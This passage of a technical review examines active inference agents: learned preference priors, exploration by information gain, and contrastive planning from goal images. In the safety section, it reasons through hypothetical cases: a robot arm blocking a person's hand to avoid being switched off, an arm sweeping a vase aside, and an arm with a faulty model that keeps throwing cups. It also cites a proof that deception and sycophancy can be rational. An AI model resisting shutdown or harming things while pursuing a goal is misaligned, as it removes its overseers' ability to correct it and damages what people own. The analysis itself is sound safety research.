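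In the mountain-car problem, agents with the fixed preference learned little, while agents with learned preferences solved the task. The information term made no significant difference. The new method also did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way of inferring a reward from demonstrations, on both the mountain car and a pole-balancing task. But copying the expert's actions worked about as well on the mountain car and better on the pole. Shin and colleagues tested only simple environments and report that training was unstable. Their experts were reinforcement learning agents from a public collection, trained with hand-written reward functions, so those rewards still shaped the preferences indirectly.

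An agent that learns its preferences from its own history needs no expert to supply them. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) describe such a method, called Pepper, in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. They first trained a world model and froze it. The agent then kept a count for each kind of state or reward, with all counts equal at the start. After every episode it added what it had just encountered to the counts, and it came to prefer whatever it had encountered most often.

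Such preferences can quickly reinforce themselves. Suppose the agent can see a grey wall, a red tile or a green tile, and each has a starting count of 1. After ten observations, eight of the wall and one of each tile, the preference for the wall is 9/13, or 0.69. The penalty, which is the negative log of the preference, is now 0.37 nats for the wall and 1.87 for each tile, so the agent looks at the wall more often and its count rises further.

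Sajid and colleagues observed much the same in a simulated room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. Their agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and an agent that started beside a wall stayed there. In a grid world with an unchanging map, the agents kept to one small area. They explored more when the researchers changed the map every 20 steps. When the map changed at every step, they went straight to one of two favourite places and ignored everything else.

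Pepper lets the preference prior follow experience, so the agent comes to prefer whatever it keeps seeing, which is close to the dark-room problem. People still influence the result. In the grid world, the agents that learned preferences over rewards had only a few categories to choose from and mostly stood on neutral tiles, so their preferences drifted towards them. Sajid and colleagues conclude that future experiments need richer categories.

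They also acknowledge that without a reward, the designer loses the only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They therefore rule out Pepper for uses that need control over behaviour, such as autonomous vehicles, unless people supervise the formation of precise preferences. Removing the human from goal-setting is possible, but an engineer with a task to complete will seldom want to do so.

### Whether the goals are the agent's own

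Wen wants agents to form and revise their own objectives, and compares this to how children generalise from particular lessons to broader principles. The philosopher Nicholas Shea doubts that any current AI system has goals of its own. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) grants that AI agents, unlike rocks or glaciers, have purposes, but argues that people imposed these from outside, while a living organism also has purposes of its own. Shea does not think that having such purposes requires living tissue, and sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could move towards having them.

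This argument still applies when an agent pursues goals its designers did not intend, and Shea extends it to AI systems that have begun to do so. The boat that circled in a lagoon had an unwanted goal, but that goal came from the game's points. Pepper is a harder case, because nobody wrote down a preference for grey walls. Still, nothing happens to the agent if it looks at something else, whereas a fish that leaves the water dies. Using the mathematics of the free-energy principle to design a robot does not give the robot such a stake in the outcome.

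Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that engineers have to build consistency and unity of purpose into AI agents, through their architecture or their training. A single objective might help with this. Expected free energy weighs all of an agent's preferences on one scale, which may make conflicts between them easier to settle, but it does not determine what those preferences are.

Wen and Shea also disagree about whether agents should depend on humans for their goals. Wen treats this dependence as a limitation that better agents should overcome, while Shea sees an opportunity to build ever more powerful tools while purposes continue to come only from living things. Experience with Pepper favours Shea's position for most practical work, since its agents became less useful as they became more independent of their designers.

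### How preferences fail

Many known failures of reward functions have counterparts in preference priors, but the experimental evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Failure | Counterpart with rewards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred end state gives no help on the way there | The arm that never learned to stack from a sparse reward | Experiment: the mountain car with a fixed preference |
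| The agent comes to prefer what it happens to see most | None for a fixed reward | Experiment: the grey walls |
| An untried plan scores better than a successful one | None for an agent that only maximises expected reward | Experiment: the nine-tile grid |
| A goal image includes irrelevant details | A reward with an irrelevant term | Argument |
| A different situation looks like the goal | The hand that seemed to be grasping an object | Argument |
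| The goal is silent about side effects | A reward that leaves out a cost | Argument |

A person who uses a picture to specify where a cup should be also unintentionally specifies irrelevant details such as the lighting, and these can outweigh the cup's position. Suppose the goal is a greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels that shows the cup on the shelf, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The preference prior is a bell curve around each pixel's value in the picture, with a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty is half the sum of the squared differences. If the cup is in the wrong place, 100 pixels may be off by 0.5, which gives a penalty of 12.5 nats. If the afternoon is slightly darker than in the picture, all 4,096 pixels may be off by 0.1, which gives a penalty of 20.5 nats. An arm that could reach either the cup or a lamp would therefore reduce the penalty more by adjusting the lamp.

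If the designer states preferences over images, every situation that produces the preferred image satisfies them equally well. For example, a photograph of the cup on the shelf, held in front of the camera, would satisfy a preference for seeing the cup there. The information term does little to prevent this, because an agent that already knows about the photograph has nothing left to find out. Preferences over hidden states would prevent it if one of those states meant "the cup is really on the shelf", but when a model learns its own states from data, the designer does not know which state that is.

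Side effects are the oldest worry of the three. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the story of King Midas, whose wish to turn things to gold needed provisions he failed to anticipate. The paper concludes that specifying desirable goals for an AI system is fundamentally difficult, and its argument applies whether the goal is a reward or a probability. An arm might have preferences of 0.9 for the cup on the shelf, 0.09 for the cup on the table and 0.01 for a broken cup. These preferences cover only the cup, so an arm that sweeps a vase off the shelf to make room scores the same as one that moves the vase aside.

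A list of outcomes specifies only what its author included. A goal image would partly solve this problem, since a vase that appears in the picture becomes part of the goal, but a vase behind the camera does not. The image also specifies too much about what is in view, including details that don't matter.

### Active inference as a safety method

Some researchers nevertheless propose active inference as a route to safer AI. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) proposes a system of many agents built on language models. Each agent would keep its beliefs and preferences in separate written statements that people could read. Higher-level agents would pass preferences down to lower-level ones, with human values at the outermost layer. Wen concedes that the usual numerical preferences are no easier to interpret than a neural network's weights,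 and that designing an agent's matrices takes deep expertise. Sentences would be easier to write and check. But "avoid spilling corrosive reagents" does not specify whether a spill is as bad as ten late assays or ten thousand, so the language model would have to supply the number the designer left out.

Wen also expects safety to follow from the mathematics itself. An agent that minimises surprise would be naturally averse to risk and respond well to correction, while a reward maximiser may explore dangerously and exploit flaws in its reward. The nine-tile grid is evidence against the predicted risk aversion, because the agents' risk term there favoured plans whose results they could not predict.

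The second conclusion does not follow either. Suppose somebody reaches for the arm's off switch while the cup is still on the table. Being switched off would leave the cup there, with a penalty of 2.41 nats, while blocking the person's hand would let the arm finish, with a penalty of 0.11 nats. The arm has a reason to accept correction only if a person has given it a preference for being corrected. Wen proposes to test the framework on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of visual puzzles. These puzzles can show whether the agents' written beliefs match their actions, but they give the agents few chances to resist being switched off.

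Another approach is to check an agent's actions from outside. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of violating any plausible reading of the safety rules exceeds a set limit. This could help with the laboratory assistant, whose score weighs a 10% chance of a spill against finishing the assay. The designer can prevent that trade only by setting an extreme preference, but a guardrail with a 1% limit would stop the assistant from pouring whatever its preferences were. People still have to write the safety rules, and the resulting guarantee would be imperfect, as the paper acknowledges. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) combines the two lines of work by using free energy to measure risk for gatekeepers in multi-agent systems.

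*Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives theoretical support to part of the case for active inference. It adapts an equilibrium concept from game theory in which agents have a model that may be wrong and act on the beliefs within it that best fit their experience. The paper proves that sycophancy and deception can be rational for an AI system with such a model. It also proves that making rewards larger or smaller does not gradually make a system safer, because safe behaviour depends on the structure of the model. It therefore recommends that designers focus less on tuning rewards and more on the agent's priors, so that the agent cannot represent unsafe beliefs.

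This is consistent with de Vries's view that the model deserves as much attention as the reward. But a designer who follows this advice has to know in advance which beliefs are unsafe, which is no easier than foreseeing every accident in a laboratory. The result also shows a danger for active inference, because an agent with correct preferences can still cause harm if its model is faulty. Suppose the arm has the right preferences about the cup, but its model has no category for a broken cup and records the pieces as "on the table". The model then predicts that throwing the cup at the shelf will succeed 20% of the time and do no harm otherwise, for an expected loss of 1.95 nats, compared with 2.41 for leaving the cup where it is. The arm therefore throws the cup, and it will keep throwing cups because it records each broken one as an outcome it predicted.

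## Exploration without a hand-set bonus

Setting preferences takes about as much human work as writing a reward, but supporters of active inference also claim an advantage in exploration, the search for the experience an agent needs before it can pursue any goal. Exploration matters most when rewards are sparse. Popov and colleagues' simulated arm never stacked one brick on another by accident, so every action received a reward of zero and the arm had nothing to learn from. In the same position, an active inference agent would still prefer the plans that would teach it the most, even if all plans looked equally bad for the goal, because information gain lowers those plans' expected free energy (EFE).

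### Noise, entropy and bonuses

Reinforcement learning has several ways to encourage exploration. The simplest is to add random noise to the agent's actions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used model-free algorithm, instead rewards the policy for its entropy, which keeps the agent from settling on one action too early. Nuijten and de Vries call both methods proxies, because each makes the agent less predictable so that it might come across something new.

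An *exploration bonus* directly rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The designer adds a number to the reward, which is high where the agent has rarely been, where its model predicts badly or where several models disagree. A well-known flaw of rewarding prediction errors is that the agent can earn the bonus forever by watching a television that shows random noise, because the noise stays unpredictable. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) points out that information gain helps to avoid this problem, because it counts only what the agent learns, and the agent learns nothing from noise. But reinforcement learning researchers have also used information gain as a bonus, so this benefit is not specific to active inference.

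Every exploration bonus needs a weight relative to the task reward. If the weight is too small, the agent ignores the bonus, and if it is too large, the agent keeps exploring when it should be doing the task. The best weight also varies between tasks. Sajid and colleagues present active inference as free of such heuristics, since exploration follows from the same formula that states the goal. Another way to explore without a bonus weight is for the agent to act on models drawn at random from its beliefs.

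### Early results on the mountain car

The 2019 study compared three agents on the mountain car task. The agent with an information term covered more combinations of position and speed than the agent that followed only the reward or the one that added noise to its actions. However, the study tested control separately from exploration, on a pendulum and a hopping robot, with dense rewards and the information term switched off.

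A year later, Tschantz and colleagues tested both together, with the free energy of the expected future as the objective. The agent trained several neural networks to predict the next state and estimated information gain from how much their predictions differed. The reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. After one episode of random actions to start its data set, the agent mastered the mountain car in a single episode. On average, an agent without the information term failed, and so did one that sought transitions with high predicted variance.

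All the agents learned equally fast on a task in which a cup has to catch a ball attached to it, probably because random movements catch the ball often enough. In a maze with no reward, a simulated four-legged robot covered more ground with the information term than with random actions. These results are averages over only four or five runs.

The preference in these experiments was a bell curve over rewards, with a variance of 1 and its peak at the highest possible reward. On the mountain car, this made a step at the goal 0.5 nats better than a step anywhere else. A smaller variance would have given the goal more weight relative to information, so choosing the variance partly served the same purpose as setting a bonus weight.

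### A network that can measure its own uncertainty

The most thorough test so far is Nuijten and de Vries's 2026 experiment. Most earlier EFE planners that explored used models whose structure researchers had supplied. Their agent started with untrained networks and had to learn how to represent the hidden state, how actions change it and how it produces observations.

To compute an information gain, the agent needs to know how uncertain its model is, but ordinary neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Nuijten and de Vries solved this with a *Bayesian last layer*. One network turns the current state and action into 32 features, and a final linear layer uses them to predict the next state. Another network predicts the observation from the state in the same way. Training gives the earlier layers a single best set of weights, but the agent keeps a probability distribution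 over the last layer's weights. Because this layer is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the agent can update the distribution by Bayesian linear regression, without sampling or an ensemble of networks.

The information gain about the transition weights then has an exact formula,

information gain = (d/2) ln(1 + φᵀSφ)

where d is the number of dimensions of the state, φ is the list of features and S is a matrix that summarises the data so far. The product φᵀSφ is large for combinations of features that the agent has rarely met and shrinks as it meets them again. In the simplest case, with one feature equal to 1 and the prior from the experiment, the product is 1/(1 + n) after n earlier visits. For a state with three dimensions, the first visit is then worth 1.04 nats, the tenth 0.14 and the hundredth 0.015. The formula ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers, so the agent can be wrong about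 what it does not know.

The agent plans by gradient descent. At each step it simulates 16 trajectories, each 40 steps long and with its own random draw of the last-layer weights. The loss for a trajectory is its negative log preference minus the information gains about both networks. The simulation is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to any planned action would change the average loss. It adjusts the whole plan ten times, carries out the first action and plans again after the next observation. It has no policy network and no estimate of value beyond the 40 steps.

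### Four tasks with a sparse reward

Nuijten and de Vries used four classic control problems. In three of them, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, swing up a pole attached to a moving cart, or raise the tip of a two-link arm (an acrobot) above a line. The fourth is the mountain car. The agent starts at rest at the bottom each time, and the reward is constant except near the goal. Observations are two to six noisy numbers, such as angles and speeds, rather than camera images.

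Each method learned from scratch over ten episodes of 300 to 500 steps, and the researchers repeated this with ten random seeds. They compared the agent with SAC and two model-based methods, PETS and MBPO. PETS plans with an ensemble of networks by sampling many action sequences and keeping the best, while MBPO trains a policy on short simulated runs. They also gave PETS an exploration bonus for disagreement within its ensemble, and chose the best of four bonus weights for each task. The table shows the percentage of steps in the goal region in the tenth episode.

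| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFE agent | 75 | 38 | 21 | 89 |
| Same agent without information terms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| PETS | 0 | 0 | 3 | 42 |
| PETS with tuned bonus | 27 | 33 | 13 | 42 |
| MBPO | 23 | 21 | 2 | 30 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Random actions | 3 | 32 | 3 | 5 |

Without the information terms, the agent did worse than random actions on three tasks. The goal was more than 40 steps away, so the preference term was the same for every trajectory the agent could simulate. The gradient was therefore zero, and the agent stayed near its starting point. By the tenth episode it had visited 0.2% of the acrobot's possible situations, compared with 17% for the full agent. On the cart-pole, random actions swing the light pole through the upright position in half of all episodes. The agent therefore came across the goal without looking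 for it, and the information terms made no difference. They were also unnecessary with dense rewards, where the agent without them solved the pendulum and the cart-pole with every seed.

The information terms had less influence on the full agent's plans as it learned. After the first episode on the pendulum, the median information gain was 0.105 nats in situations the agent had not visited and 0.038 in those it had. By the tenth episode, the information terms contributed about 0.03 nats per step, while the penalty for being away from the goal was 6.9, so the preference for the goal determined the plan. In longer runs of 100 episodes, performance did not decline.

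Removing the information terms left the agent with no way to explore, since it carries out its plans without added noise. The zeros therefore show that these tasks require exploration, but not that EFE explores better than a bonus does. The comparison with the tuned version of PETS is a closer test of that. Across all possible pairings of the two methods' seeds, the EFE agent did better in 90% of pairs on the pendulum and 88% on the acrobot. But it also beat PETS by a wide margin on the cart-pole, where exploration played no part, so some of its lead must come from its model or its planner. PETS also used smaller networks than in its published version, to match the EFE agent's.

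The mountain car result is the weakest of the four. The standard version of the task ends when the car reaches the goal, but Nuijten and de Vries let the episode continue. A car that passes the hilltop then rolls to the edge of the track and stays there unless it drives back, which is why an agent taking random actions spent 32% of its steps in the goal region. The EFE agent's share fell from 66% in its second episode to 38% in its tenth, because its preference peaked on the slope just below the hilltop and it tried to stop there. The difference between the EFE agent and PETS with the bonus was not statistically significant.

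Nuijten and de Vries also changed their measure after the runs. They had planned to count successful tenth episodes, but random actions usually met that standard on the acrobot. They report both measures, and most conclusions hold under either. Under the original measure, the lead over PETS with the bonus is significant on the mountain car (20 successes in 20 runs against 10) but not on the acrobot (20 against 18). The new measure reverses this result, with a significant lead only on the acrobot.

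The researchers gave the agent the reward function and used the exponential of the reward as its preference prior, so the agent did not have to discover what counted as success. PETS and MBPO received the same function, so the comparison is fair, but the experiment tests learning to reach a goal that somebody has already written as a reward.

### The weight inside the preference

Nuijten and de Vries acknowledge that the exploration weight has not disappeared. It has become the scale of the preference. If r is the reward, a preference prior proportional to exp(r/τ) gives each outcome a cost of −r/τ, up to a constant. Multiplying the whole objective by τ does not change which plan is best, and turns it into

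−r − τ × information gain

The temperature τ is therefore exactly the weight of an exploration bonus.

In the choice between two boxes, an agent with preferences of 0.7 for a prize and 0.3 for none opens box 2. That box scores 0.085 nats worse on preference than box 1, whose odds the agent already knows, but opening it provides 0.69 nats of information. If the designer multiplies the log-odds of the preference by 10, the preference for a prize rises from 0.7 to about 0.9998. The gap between the boxes then grows to 0.85 nats, more than the information is worth, so the agent opens box 1. Its beliefs and preferred outcome are the same, and only the strength of the preference has changed. A designer who chose 0.7 to mean "I would like a prize" may not have realised that the number also determined how curious the agent would be.

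This matters more in practice if the designer must choose the scale precisely. In their main experiment, Nuijten and de Vries set τ to 1 for every task, which made the goal about 7 nats better than any other situation. They then tried other values on three tasks, with six seeds each.

| τ (weight of information) | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
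| 0.1, 0.3 and 1 | 6 of 6 at each | 6 of 6 at each | 6 of 6 at each |
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 10 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

A tenfold range of preference scales worked on all three. The bonus for PETS was harder to set. Its best weight was 10 on the pendulum, 1 on the mountain car, 0.1 on the acrobot and 0 on the cart-pole. With a weight of 1 or 10, PETS failed on the cart-pole with all six seeds. The two methods differ in more than their weights, though, so this is only indirect evidence that a preference scale is easier to choose.

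The four tasks also use the same form of reward, with the same 7-nat gap, so it is less surprising that one scale suited them all. Nuijten and de Vries expect the right scale to change on larger problems, because information gain grows with the number of dimensions and the preference does not. In an entirely new situation, their formula gives about 1 nat of information about the transitions for a state with 3 dimensions and would give about 100 nats for one with 300, while the goal would still be worth 7 nats.

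### Attempts to derive the weight

Cooper and Velasquez (2026) go further in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, arguing that active inference fixes the weight at 1 because it measures both the goal and the information in nats. In one of their tests, an agent can inspect four slot-machine arms before it pulls one, but loses 0.5 points per inspection. The best arm gives 10 points and the others give 1. With a weight of 1, the agent found the best arm 87% of the time and earned 6.27 points on average, compared with 70% and 5.65 points without an information term.

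But these agents use the task's points directly as the goal term, so one point counts as one nat. The theory doesn't set that rate. If the designer divided every reward by 100, the task would be the same, but information would count for 100 times as much. Cooper and Velasquez showed the effect of such a change by also running the agent with a weight of 100. It made about 12 inspections per episode and found the best arm almost every time, but earned only 3.78 points. They concede that EFE "does not eliminate the weight" and that a weight of 1 leads to too much exploration when mistakes lose few points. Across five tasks, the weight that earned the most was 0.5 or 1, so their default suited the point scales they tested.

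*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on how the designer writes its preferences. An agent in a grid had to reach the right one of two goals, and only a cue at the end of a side corridor revealed which one was right. Kouw first set preferences of 0.998 for a reward, 0.001 for a loss and 0.001 for neither. Each step without a result therefore carried a penalty of 6.9 nats, the same as a loss, while learning which goal was right could add only 0.69 nats. The EFE agent never visited the cue and reached the right goal in 45% of 200 trials. Kouw then rewrote the preferences so that a blind gamble was worse than waiting. The same planner visited the cue every time and succeeded in all but one trial.

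Kouw proposes calculating the weight instead. The designer sets a minimum amount of information that each plan must provide, and an algorithm finds the smallest weight that meets this requirement. Kouw sets the minimum to the entropy of the preference prior. A weight of 1 gives ordinary EFE. In the grid, however, no plan could provide that much information, so the weight rose to 1,000, the upper limit Kouw had set by hand. The agent then always visited the cue and succeeded in 84% of trials, fewer than the EFE agent with the rewritten preferences.

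Other researchers treat the weight as an explicit part of active inference. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove that an EFE agent with enough curiosity learns the truth and limits its losses along the way. They also give guidelines for tuning the curiosity coefficient, since setting it too low leads to short-sighted choices and setting it too high leads to needless exploration. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) describes the coefficient as an exchange rate between knowledge and goals, and adjusts it as the agent learns. These proposals make the trade-off easier to see and control, but they give up the idea that the formula determines it.

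### Agents with no preferences at all

Another line of research removes the goal instead of the bonus. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* introduced the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which an agent tries to keep as many different futures open as it can. In its simplest form, the agent maximises the discounted entropy of its own future actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that could always choose freely among five moves would collect ln 5 = 1.61 nats per step, or 161 in total. A dead agent has only one option and collects nothing, so the agent avoids death even though nobody gave it a preference for staying alive.

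In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) compared such an agent with an active inference agent in a five-by-five grid. Food appeared and disappeared at two opposite corners, and an agent had to visit a corner to find out whether it had food. Each step used one unit of energy, and an agent that ran out died. The active inference agent preferred all situations except death equally, and chose actions with probability proportional to exp(−dG), where G is the expected free energy and d controls how strictly the agent follows its best plan.

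With d at 10, the active inference agent lived for about 4,900 steps but spent nearly all its time at one food source. With d at 0.5, it used both sources but lived for only about 540 steps. With d at 0.8, it lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent, but it travelled between the two sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, while the maximum occupancy agent did so 13.3 times. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that the maximum occupancy agent explores and survives at once, while the active inference agent has to trade one for the other.

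The design of the grid partly explains this result. Only facts about the food were hidden, so the information term drew the agent to the same corners as hunger did and gave it no reason to go anywhere else. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more widely where there is more to find out. Both agents also knew the rules of the grid from the start, so their trips between corners measure how varied their behaviour was, whereas the pendulum agent explored to learn how its world worked.

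The active inference agent also depended on a penalty for dying that the researchers chose by hand. They had given death a preference of one in a million, which implies a penalty of about 1,382 nats. At that value the agent lived much longer but barely explored. With no penalty, it often preferred starving to being well fed. They used 100, which let it both survive and explore but corresponds to a preference for death of 0.37. The maximum occupancy agent needed no such number, although its designers still had to decide that death leaves only one action.

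*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats both approaches as ways of maximising entropy under a constraint. According to Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's summary of its argument, the main difference is that active inference makes explicit the constraint that keeps the agent alive, while maximum occupancy leaves it implicit. An explicit constraint is useful to an engineer because it can also be used to specify a task. A maximum occupancy agent has no preference for a cup being on a shelf, so it would put one there only if that left it with more options.

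## Why camera images are hard for active inference, and a contrastive remedy

In Nuijten and de Vries's exploration experiments, an observation consisted of two to six numbers, such as angles and speeds. Even a small colour image from a robot's camera, at 64 by 64 pixels, contains 12,288 numbers, and none of them directly gives the position of the arm or the cup. Images make it harder for an active inference agent to learn its model, compare outcomes with the goal and measure its own uncertainty. They also add to the already large amount of work needed to search for plans.

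### Why pixels make a poor model and a poor goal

When an agent learns its generative model from images, the accuracy term of the free energy usually measures how well the model reconstructs each image. Researchers call such a model *likelihood-based*. This measure weights every pixel equally, whether or not it matters for the task.

Suppose the arm's camera also shows a tree through a window. The image is greyscale, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the model puts a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each pixel's predicted brightness. A reconstruction that leaves out the cup might be off by 0.5 on 100 pixels, which adds 12.5 nats to the free energy. One that blurs the moving leaves might be off by 0.2 on 2,000 pixels, which adds 40 nats. A network that can reconstruct only one of the two accurately lowers its free energy more by learning to reconstruct the leaves. Mazzaglia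 and colleagues add that reconstruction needs large networks and can take a lot of computation.

Pixel differences are also a bad measure of progress towards a goal. In a blog post about their work, Mazzaglia and colleagues use a picture of a robot arm touching a red sphere as the goal. When they add random noise to the picture, its mean squared difference from the original is 21.74. A clean picture of the arm in a wrong pose differs by only 15.22, so this measure ranks the wrong pose as closer to the goal than the correct pose with noise.

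Even without noise, two images can look very different although a single action separates them. In an example from the paper, the goal is behind a closed door. An agent standing in front of the door only has to open it, but sees nothing that resembles the goal. An agent that tries to reduce the pixel distance to the goal image therefore has no reason to walk up to the door.

### Too many plans, or too short a horizon

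An agent could discover what is behind the door by planning ahead, but the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 four-step plans, as in Torresan and colleagues' nine-tile grid, and 4¹⁵, or about a billion, fifteen-step plans. An agent that scored a million plans per second would need about 18 minutes to score them all and choose one action. Tschantz and colleagues point out that if the actions are continuous, like the torque on a joint, there are infinitely many plans.

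A shorter horizon makes the search manageable, but the goal may then be too far away for any plan to reach. In that case, a preference that only separates the goal from everything else gives every plan the same score. This kept Nuijten and de Vries's agent near its starting point when they removed its information terms. Lengthening the horizon helps, but going from four steps to fifteen multiplies the number of plans by about four million.

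### Uncertainty in large networks

Information gain can guide an agent while its preferences are flat, but an agent with an overconfident network expects to learn little where it has the most to learn. Images also make information gain harder to calculate. One way to compute it is as the difference between two entropies, each summed over all the numbers in the image. If the network's estimate of one entropy is off by 0.001 nats per number, always in the same direction, the total error for an image of about 12,000 numbers is about 12 nats. That is far more than the information gained by finding out whether a door is on the left or the right, which is at most 0.69 nats.

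### The first deep active inference agents

The first active inference agents with deep neural networks solved some of these problems and avoided others. *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (Millidge, 2019) handled the large number of possible plans by training a network to estimate the expected free energy (EFE) of each action. The network learns these estimates step by step, as many reinforcement learning agents learn returns, so the agent never has to follow a plan to its end. The agent performed about as well as two standard reinforcement learning methods at balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a simulated spacecraft. However, it received the state directly instead of images, and Millidge used the task's reward in place of the log preference.

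Tschantz and colleagues still searched over plans, but not exhaustively. At each step, their 2019 agent sampled 1,000 plans of 12 steps, kept the best 100, and sampled new plans similar to those, repeating this for ten rounds. In the exploration test, it measured its uncertainty with a probability distribution over its network's weights. It also preferred high rewards. The researchers left images to future work.

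Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) used images in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*. Their agent planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which mainly explores the promising branches of the tree of possible futures. A "habitual" network learned to imitate the choices the search produced, then steered later searches towards likely actions. The agent estimated its model's uncertainty by running its networks repeatedly with random units switched off and comparing the predictions. Its tasks included sorting shapes by moving them around a small picture and finding rewards in a simulated three-dimensional arena.

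This agent still took its preferences from the reward, and for the arena, the researchers collected training data with a hand-written rule that moved it towards the greenest pixels. It was also slow, taking about 26 hours to train on the shapes and about four days to produce the learning curves with the full tree search. In the shape task, agents with information terms explored more than an agent that only maximised reward, but collected about as much reward. Fountas and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the full EFE has any advantage for maximising reward. In a rerun reported in *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021), their agent solved up to 84.1% of the shape task.

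Later work found a more basic problem. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built a deep agent piece by piece and tried five definitions of the EFE on the shape task. Only versions that maximised reward solved it. One version that minimised EFE kept choosing "down". Its information term favoured a small difference between the state the model predicted and the state it inferred from the next image. The agent kept this difference small by repeating one action until it learned to predict the result accurately. "Down" was the best action to repeat because it earned zero on average, while the others lost points. This is the reverse of seeking information, which requires observations that change the agent's beliefs. The published version (2024) adds simulations in which the term makes an agent lose information, and concludes that the right formula for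 deep agents is still an open question.

Mazzaglia and colleagues had a different objection to using rewards as preferences. In their view, this downplays active inference's potential to provide a self-supervised objective. Their 2021 agent receives a goal image and no reward.

### Learning by matching images with states

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. In this agent, each pair is a state and an image. The network only has to pick from a batch the image that matches a given state, rather than generate that image.

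The derivation starts from the free energy of an image o,

F = KL(q(s | o) ‖ p(s)) − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

where p(s) is the model's prediction of the state from the previous state and action. The last term is the one that requires reconstruction. Mazzaglia and colleagues add ln p(o), the log probability of the image in the data. Training cannot change this number, so adding it does not affect which network is best:

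F + ln p(o) = KL(q(s | o) ‖ p(s)) − E_q[ln p(o | s) − ln p(o)]

The average of the last term over many images is the *mutual information* I(S; O), which measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the image. It depends only on the ratio of p(o | s) to p(o), which is how much more likely the image becomes once the state is known. A network can learn this ratio without generating images.

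To do so, it turns the image into one list of numbers, h(o), and the state into another, g(s), and takes their dot product as a score, f(o, s). It then compares the score of the matching image with the scores of all K images in a batch, including the matching one. The result is a lower bound on the mutual information, called the noise-contrastive estimate (NCE):

I(S; O) ≥ I_NCE = E[f(o, s) − ln((1/K) Σⱼ exp f(oⱼ, s))]

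If the network picks each image with probability proportional to exp f, the expression in square brackets equals ln K plus the log of the probability of picking the right one.

For example, suppose the state is "cup on the shelf" and the batch contains four images, one of which shows it. If the matching image scores 3 and the others score 0, the network picks correctly with probability 0.87, and the estimate is ln 4 + ln 0.87 = 1.25 nats. If the network cannot distinguish a cup on the shelf from a cup on the table, a second image may also score 3, and the estimate drops to 0.64 nats. Training therefore pushes the network to encode whatever distinguishes the images, while details that all four share do not affect the estimate.

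Replacing the mutual information with this estimate gives the *contrastive free energy*:

F_NCE = KL(q(s | o) ‖ p(s)) − I_NCE

Mazzaglia and colleagues describe this as an upper bound on the free energy, and therefore on surprisal. Strictly, the bound holds only after adding back the average surprisal of the images, which nobody can compute for camera data. That term is constant, so leaving it out doesn't affect training. But without it, F_NCE can be negative and no longer measures how surprising the images are.

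The estimate also can never exceed ln K. In the smallest of the experiments, each batch contained 50 sequences of seven images, so each state was compared with its matching image and 349 wrong ones, six from its own sequence and 343 from the others. The limit was therefore ln 350, or 5.9 nats, and training didn't reward the network for encoding more than it needed to tell 350 images apart. This saves a great deal of capacity, but the network may also leave out relevant details. For example, a hairline crack in the cup would seldom help to identify an image, even if it determined whether the cup would break when lifted.

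### A goal image in place of a reward

The agent chooses its actions with a similar formula. The ordinary EFE averages over the outcomes that the agent predicts, which means generating future images. Mazzaglia and colleagues average over the *preferred* outcomes instead, so the image in the formula is always the goal image õ. They again add a constant, ln p̃(õ), and with Bayes' rule the objective becomes

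KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E[ln p(õ | s) − ln p(õ)] − H(a | s)

where s is a predicted future state and H(a | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. They set the divergence to zero to rule out wishful planning. The middle term contains the same ratio as before, so the score that the network has already learned can replace it:

G_NCE = −E[f(õ, s) − ln((1/K) Σⱼ exp f(oⱼ, s))] − H(a | s)

A future state scores highly if it matches the goal image much better than it matches a batch of other images from the agent's experience. The agent can calculate this score from the predicted state alone, without predicting the camera image.

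Mazzaglia and colleagues write the middle term as a mutual information, which they acknowledge is an abuse of notation. The goal image and the predicted state come from different moments, so the term measures how well they match, not how much the agent would learn. As Nuijten and de Vries note, this agent has no information-gain term. Mazzaglia and colleagues compare the effect of the batch to minimising ambiguity, because it favours states that are easy to tell apart. But a robot next to a light switch would get no credit for turning on the light to find out where the door is. Only the action entropy still encourages exploration, and its weight is 0.0003, so an even choice among four actions contributes 0.0004 nats.

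### Planning with an actor and a utility network

Finding the sequence of actions with the lowest G_NCE by search would still require comparing a billion plans. The agent avoids this search through *amortised planning*, which means training a network in advance to propose good actions directly. This action network, or actor, chooses an action for each state. A utility network estimates the total G_NCE the agent will accumulate from a given state over an unlimited future if it keeps following the actor.

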